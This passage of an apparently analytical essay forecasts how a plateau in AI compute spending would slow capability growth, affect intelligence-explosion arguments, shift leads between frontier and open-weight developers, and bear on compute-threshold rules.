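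The result supports a constant γ, but only for two families of models, both from before reasoning training was widely used. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute rises, the fit improved to 0.972 and the forecast delays from a slowdown grew, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

### The original forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

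If the seven-month trend simply continued, AI systems would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. In the model with slower compute growth, that date moves to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI systems reach a given task length at 50% reliability first, so more of the progress towards the 80% milestone happens during the slowdown. Long tasks are also delayed more than short ones, because systems become able to do short tasks earlier.

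### An example with faster progress

Horizons now double faster than every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. If that pace goes with compute growth of 4x a year, the model gives the following doubling times after a spending plateau:

- at 1.49x a year, 4 months × log(4) ÷ log(1.49) ≈ 14 months
- at 1.4x a year, 4 months × log(4) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 16.5 months.

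The size of the slowdown also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled progress as depending on both compute and human researchers, with two thirds of the weight on researchers. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is larger when compute growth falls further, as the table shows. Each row uses their parameters and starts from a four-month doubling time at 4x compute growth.

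| Algorithmic progress after the plateau | Doubling time at 1.49x compute growth | Doubling time at 1.4x compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on compute alone | 14 months | 16.5 months |
| Depends on compute and staff, and staff keeps growing 1.6x a year | 10 months | 11 months |
| Depends on compute and staff, and staff stops growing | 16 months | 19 months |
| Continues at its old rate regardless of compute | 6 months | 6.5 months |

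The third row is more plausible than the second because a developer that can't raise its compute budget will probably hire more slowly too. In the last row, where algorithmic progress continues at its old rate, even a severe fall in compute growth makes the doubling time only about 1.6 times as long.

### What has changed since November 2025

The seven-month doubling trend soon became outdated. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, puts recent growth at about 10x a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about 3x a year before 2024.

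Part of the change came from new measurements. In January, METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%, or only about five weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

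The newest measurements are the least certain. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and said this was near the limit of what its tasks can measure. METR describes values above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evidence for faster growth is therefore good up to about early 2026 and weak after that.

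Compute growth alone does not explain the faster growth in time horizons. Horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute used to grow at about the same rate. If that relationship still held, horizons doubling every four months would require R&D compute to grow about 8x a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5x in 2025, and its R&D compute probably grew less. Something else must have contributed, or the relationship between compute and horizons changed.

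Reasoning training is one possible cause of the recent four-month doubling time for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of developers' compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. If the doubling time then returns to seven months with compute growing 4x a year, it would be about 29 months with compute growing 1.4x a year.

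OpenAI has also raised its compute plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. This changes their dates but not the proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth, which holds for any path of compute. The faster horizon trend is a more serious problem because they assumed that the ratio between the two growth rates is constant. That ratio may have since risen by half or more, and nobody knows whether it will stay there.

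The table shows how much this matters if compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x at the start of 2029 and progress slows immediately. The starting point is a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, with a month equal to 167 working hours and a year equal to 2,000.

| Task length at 50% reliability | 4-month doubling, no plateau | 4-month doubling, plateau in 2029 | 7-month doubling, no plateau | 7-month doubling, plateau in 2029 |
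|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| One year | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Ten years | 2029 | 2031 | 2032 | 2042 |

Both trends reach one-month tasks before the plateau, so the 2033 forecast for 50% reliability looks too late. A plateau in 2029 would still cause long delays for harder tasks if progress returned to its older rate.

These horizons are also a weaker measure of useful work than they seem. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The automation of such tasks would be among the most delayed by slower compute growth.

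### Whether AI researchers could replace extra compute

The strongest objection to the model is that AI systems may soon do much of the research on better algorithms. If so, the number and quality of researchers could grow quickly even when the number of chips does not. Better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. If this loop sped up progress without new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

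Offsetting the slowdown would take much less than explosive algorithmic progress. To keep effective compute growing 15x a year while physical compute grows 1.4x, developers would have to improve algorithmic efficiency by about 10.7x a year instead of 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 1.8 times the old rate. But they would have to sustain that rate while improvements got harder to find and experimental compute grew slowly.

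#### The compute-bottleneck reply

Researchers need to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Economists often describe such a case with a formula for two inputs, here compute K and research labor L:

speed of progress = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. With compute fixed, the maximum is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times today's speed:

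- 2 times at ρ = −1
- about 6 times at ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI took from US manufacturing
- 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

Tom Davidson examined this argument in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers a maximum below 10 implausible, since unlimited expert labor could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the training process. Estimates from manufacturing also describe the effect of hiring more workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, so extrapolating them to changes of several orders of magnitude is very uncertain.

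Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a developer run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Davidson replies that the world's chips can run fewer experiments of that size than they could ten years ago, because the largest runs grew faster than total compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the claim that progress depends only on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a period when compute barely grows, because the compute available for smaller experiments rose in every one of those ten years.

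He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, where an explosion means that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labor can replace compute. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure was the elasticity of substitution. Labor can largely replace compute if the value is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress from speeding up.

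Two reasonable methods gave opposite answers. Counting all research compute gave an estimate of 2.58, which would permit an explosion. The estimate fell to −0.10 when the count was of experiments near the size of the largest models. That is not statistically different from zero, and it would rule out an explosion unless ideas became easier to find over time. Both estimates used only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so neither deserves much confidence.

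Some newer work does not address how slower compute growth affects AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI systems can replace human researchers, but explicitly excludes cases in which a lack of compute for training or experiments prevents an intelligence explosion.

#### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong the loop must be for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff. Whitfill is one of the coauthors. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

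- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both roughly tripled each year
- the number of index points gained when the logarithm of effective compute rises by 1, about 6.5
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, which nobody has measured well.

The third number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The estimate of its actual value is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

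The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point. The threshold is uncertain as well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI research that put the first number at 1.2 to 1.9. Those values would lower the threshold to 8–13%, a range that includes 9%.

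A loop below the threshold would speed up progress, but progress would still depend on compute. At 60% of the required strength, each improvement leads to further improvements worth 0.6 times the original, then 0.36 times, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. A given rate of compute growth would then produce much faster progress than before, which is one possible explanation for the recent rise in time horizons. But if compute and staff both grew more slowly, progress would eventually slow in the same proportion, unless the loop kept getting stronger.

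The laboratories' own measures suggest that AI is contributing more to AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems carried out 26% of Anthropic's R&D work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems internally grew 100-fold in six months.

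OpenAI's figure also shows a limit on using AI systems as researchers. They run on the same chips as experiments, so after a plateau a company could add more of them only by reducing the compute each one needs or by taking chips from other uses.

Evidence suggests that AI has done less to produce discoveries than to increase the amount of work done. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, after human contributors had already made that training 33 times faster. The AI models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a similar observation by several researchers, that autonomous systems have so far found mainly easy improvements. The Decoder also reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

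Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. In the extreme case, a new method brings no benefit until developers can train a large enough model, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. Flat budgets would give them more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size.

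In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence on compute mixed. The proportional model is therefore a reasonable forecast if people still lead most AI research, but it becomes less reliable the further automation advances before the plateau.

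### The delay between compute and progress

AI progress would slow some time after compute growth does. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and a training run can take three months or more. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

The commenter also thought that easy gains in algorithmic progress would run out only gradually. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate.

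Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay in their forecasts because they expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months while compute is growing fast. Under their equation, adjustment takes longer after a steep slowdown. With β = 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the rate of further progress on the same experimental compute. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.4x a year, the rate of algorithmic progress then takes a little over a year to halve. With β = 0.5, it takes almost two and a half years, close to the commenter's guess.

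For a year or two, a forecaster who tracked only AI capabilities could therefore conclude that the plateau had no effect. Those extra years of fast progress would also give AI systems more time to become useful researchers.

### Limits of data and reasoning training

Compute growth can also become less valuable before it slows. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens if it used a common design that activates only a small part of the model for each token. Developers might have about 100 trillion, so they would have to repeat them 14 times. Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that up to five repetitions work almost as well as new text, and that repetitions beyond about 15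 add little benefit.

Training models to reason on checkable problems can partly replace training on text. In May 2025, Nesov doubted that this would scale, because some experiments suggested that it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. In those experiments, the trained models did better than the original models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many, sometimes as many as 400.

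The rapid growth of time horizons since then makes a low limit on reasoning training less likely, at least for software. It is weaker evidence against such a limit in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect feedback to be slower and more expensive. If progress slows first in fields without checkable answers, a plateau in compute would make it harder for them to catch up with software.

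### Consequences for AI timelines

If progress follows compute, the chance of reaching a new level of ability in any one year is highest before the plateau. Suppose a forecaster does not know how much effective compute some capability requires, and gives each tenfold increase a 5% chance of being the one that reaches it. The yearly chance then depends on how quickly effective compute grows:

| Period | Growth in effective compute | Chance per year |
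|---|---|---|
| Before the plateau | 15x a year | 5.9% |
| After it, if algorithmic progress follows compute | 1.9x a year | 1.4% |
| After it, if algorithmic progress continues at its old rate | 5.2x a year | 3.6% |

In the second row, transformative AI is as likely to arrive in about four years of the plateau as in one year before it. A forecaster who accepts this reasoning should expect transformative AI either fairly soon or much later, with a lower probability in between. The delay described above would move the drop in yearly probability to about two or three years after compute growth slows.

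A plateau in spending would also be evidence that the capability is harder to reach than it had seemed, because developers are most likely to stop raising budgets if their systems have earned less than investors hoped. The chance per year should then fall by more than the table shows. But a new idea that needs little compute could arrive in any year, so the chance in later years would stay above some minimum.

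Several forecasters expect a slowdown of this kind. Nesov thinks transformative AI could take decades if it does not arrive with roughly 2030 levels of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks each tenfold increase in compute for the main training phase now brings less practical benefit than it used to. He also thinks reasoning training still has room to grow but will soon use as much compute as the main phase.

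A forecast can combine slower growth with short timelines. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the current pace will not last, but gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, because so much progress could happen before the slowdown.

Others expect automation to matter more than compute. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic considers a stall caused by energy or chip shortages unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. That is weak evidence about a plateau, since spending and compute were still rising quickly when it made this judgment. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

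In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record on past predictions) gave 8%.

The disagreement is largely about whether spending will level off before AI systems can do nearly all AI research. If spending levels off in 2028 or 2029 and AI systems still need human researchers to lead the work, the proportional model should hold fairly well and timelines would lengthen by years. If AI systems can do nearly all the research by then, the plateau would limit their experiments but might no longer determine how fast AI progresses.

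## What happens to the leaders' advantage after a plateau

A spending plateau would slow both the developers with the most compute and many of those trying to catch up. The leaders' advantage could grow on one measure and shrink on another.

### Three measures of a lead

- The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the compute that the leader has today.
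- The capability gap is the difference in what their models can do, for example in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

As with one-time gains, the catch-up time is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the follower's growth factor. The table shows catch-up times for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Case | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Catch-up time | Compute ratio after three years |
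|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 5x | 5x | 1.4 years | 10 |
| Both budgets flat | 1.4x | 1.4x | 6.8 years | 10 |
| Only the leader's budget flat | 1.4x | 2x | 3.3 years | 3.4 |

If both budgets stop growing, the ratio stays at 10 but the catch-up time becomes almost five times as long. If only the leader's budget stops growing, the ratio falls by two thirds in three years, but the follower still needs more than twice as long to reach the leader's present compute as it would have during the boom.

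Most published estimates of a lead measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two figures are equal while growth is steady but diverge after a plateau. On the day growth falls from 5x to 1.4x a year, the leader had the follower's compute only 1.4 years earlier, but the follower needs 6.8 years to reach the leader's present compute. The backward-looking figure then rises by about nine and a half months every year, and after three years it is 3.8 years.

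The capability gap depends on how capability responds to compute. In the time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A leader with ten times the follower's compute can therefore complete 28-hour tasks when the follower can complete 10-hour ones, and 280-hour tasks when the follower reaches 100 hours. The difference in hours grows even though the ratio stays the same. The main argument for convergence relies on a model's prediction error, which doesn't follow this pattern.

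### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually cancel the advantage of larger budgets. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57x a year. Hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms 2.8x a year for both. Their scaling law is:

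loss = 1,070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses. Both models' errors approach this floor, so the gap between them must eventually shrink. The table is calculated from the formula, assuming $1,000 initially buys 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

| Years elapsed | Compute ratio | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
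| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 (largest) |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.03 |

By the fifteenth year the leader would be spending about $200 billion on one run, so its budget would probably have levelled off before then. Gundlach and colleagues tested a halt in investment growth after five years and found little effect on the gap. With that halt, their formula gives a ten-year gap of 0.06 instead of 0.09.

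That test assumes hardware and algorithms keep improving at their old rates. Once the compute ratio is fixed, only this shared progress narrows the gap, which then halves every 3.3 years. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.4x a year, the gap would halve every 6.6 years. A plateau could therefore delay convergence even though it stops the leader from pulling further ahead in compute.

A small gap in loss can still matter. When Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the leader's advantage starts small, grows and then disappears. It lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. For example, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in 12%. Leaders could therefore keep an advantage on long tasks after followers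 have nearly matched them on short ones.

The model also assumes that developers train on a fixed body of human text. The researchers are unsure whether the model holds for reasoning training or training on artificial data, since these methods change both what an AI system learns and how well it learns it. This is a serious limitation because reasoning training has probably contributed to the recent growth in time horizons.

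Their evidence from real models is mixed, with cheap access to good models spreading faster than the ability to train them. Models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best available score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when the researchers grouped models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

Followers would catch up sooner if their budgets kept rising after the leader's had stopped. Better hardware helps both sides equally, so the time needed to catch up depends only on the follower's spending. A tenfold gap closes in 4.3 years if that spending grows 1.7x a year, and in 12.6 years if it grows 1.2x.

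Chinese developers are one group that might catch up with the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they are unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Chinese chip makers are more likely to catch up over a longer period, and a plateau among US developers would give them more time. However, if disappointing revenue caused the plateau, investors would probably cut followers' budgets too.

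### The case for lasting leads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training does not by itself help followers catch up. They distinguish two effects:

- Under the access effect, the cost of reaching a given capability falls, so more developers can afford it.
- Under the performance effect, every budget buys a better model, including the largest budget.

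OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. By 2023, OpenAI was ahead again with GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

In the simplest version of the model, every developer's budget stays constant, so it describes a plateau better than the present boom. Leaders still discover new capabilities first and lose only the extra advantage that comes from raising their budgets faster than everyone else.

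A plateau could also slow the access effect. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the cost of a given capability would fall about 5.2x a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford it after 1.4 years. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, the cost would fall only about 1.9x a year and the wait would be 3.6 years. For a developer with a thousandth of the budget, the wait would rise from about 4 years to 11.

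Pilz and colleagues accept that the leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer makes it noticeably better. But in fields such as trading and litigation, where one side wins at the other's expense, a slightly better model may bring most of the reward. Leaders can also keep customers by building models into products that people already use.

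Concentration of compute strengthens the leaders' position. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the world's AI compute before the plateau, followers will have less left to rent. The leaders' revenue also pays for research that smaller companies can't afford, and it could keep doing so after outside investors stop funding growth.

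The leaders could lose that revenue. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. If customers switch to cheaper models that are good enough, the leaders will have less to spend on staying ahead.

Secrecy slows followers as well. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost none of these details for GPT-4. But methods still spread when researchers change jobs or work out what a rival did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

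Followers can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this makes a follower's compute several times more effective, which is probably not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. It works only if the leaders sell access to their best models. Leaders can also run more copies of those models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

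### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the best public evidence about followers. Many come from Chinese developers with much less compute than the leaders.

| Test | Period | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
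| Cyber tasks (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI calculated the general figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This gives a lag of four months, which rises to six if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. The average capability gap in early 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

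These figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some leading companies also do not release their strongest models.

In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on the Chinese model GLM-5.2's cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI has fewer of these tests and treats the comparison as weaker evidence.

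AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An early check suggests that they had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing center, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

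Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest estimate of the cyber lag, for GLM-5.3. It uses different tests from AISI's, so we can't tell from the two results whether the lag has grown since the summer. A model that trails the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

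### Why a lag measured in a boom may not last

The lag between models is a poor guide to the gap in their training compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had reached less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Even at 5x a year, compute takes a year and a half to grow elevenfold, so Kimi's developers must have relied mainly on better methods, better data or the outputs of stronger models.

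At least two explanations fit a stable lag, and they imply opposite outcomes after a plateau. The example here uses the stricter six-month lag and the 8-point gap, and assumes that progress slows to about a quarter of its present rate, as it would if effective compute grew 1.9x a year instead of 15x.

| What determines the lead | Lag after the plateau | Capability gap after the plateau |
|---|---|---|
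| The leader's larger compute | about two years | 8 points |
| The time needed to copy the leader | 6 months | about 2 points |

If followers trail because they have less compute, they will stay 8 points behind and take longer to make up the difference. If they trail because copying takes about six months, the gap will shrink, because leaders will gain less ground in those six months. Both causes probably contribute, but it is impossible to separate them while everyone's compute is growing fast, because both then produce a steady lag.

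The open-weight lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their models. Meta championed open releases but later backed away from them, while Baidu moved toward them after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest followers stopped publishing, the measured lag would grow even if they were catching up with the leaders.

### Rules based on a fixed amount of compute

Some rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and US policy has used 10<sup>26</sup>. More developers could still cross these thresholds after a plateau, because the same budget would buy more compute every year.

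For example, suppose all budgets stop growing in 2029. If the 2025 cost estimate used earlier is right and prices fall 1.4x a year, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $46 million that year. Suppose also that 5 developers can spend $1 billion on a run, 20 can spend $100 million, 100 can spend $10 million and 500 can spend $1 million.

| Year | Cost of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers able to pay |
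|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $46 million | 25 |
| 2034 | $8.6 million | 125 |
| 2041 | $0.8 million | 625 |

The number of developers rises 25-fold in 12 years without any increase in spending. The budgets are invented, and some developers who could pay would lack the skill or data. But any spread of budgets below the cost of a training run would produce this kind of growth.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models instead of developers. In its cautious scenario, investment levels off once companies have finished the clusters already under construction, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. Even so, 61 models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030, compared with 235 if past trends continued. Far fewer would exceed a threshold closer to the frontier. In the cautious scenario, no model passes 10<sup>28</sup>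 FLOP before 2029.

Regulators could raise the compute threshold over time so that it covers only the leaders. This would be easier after a plateau, because the threshold would need to rise tenfold only about every seven years, instead of every 17 months at present growth.

Raising the compute threshold would leave out more models that are as capable as earlier frontier ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, already below the EU's threshold, while GPT-5 was well above it. As algorithms improve, a rule meant to cover a specific dangerous ability would need a lower threshold every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute alone may not keep powerful models from spreading, and suggest that governments either monitor many more systems or regulate data and algorithms as well.
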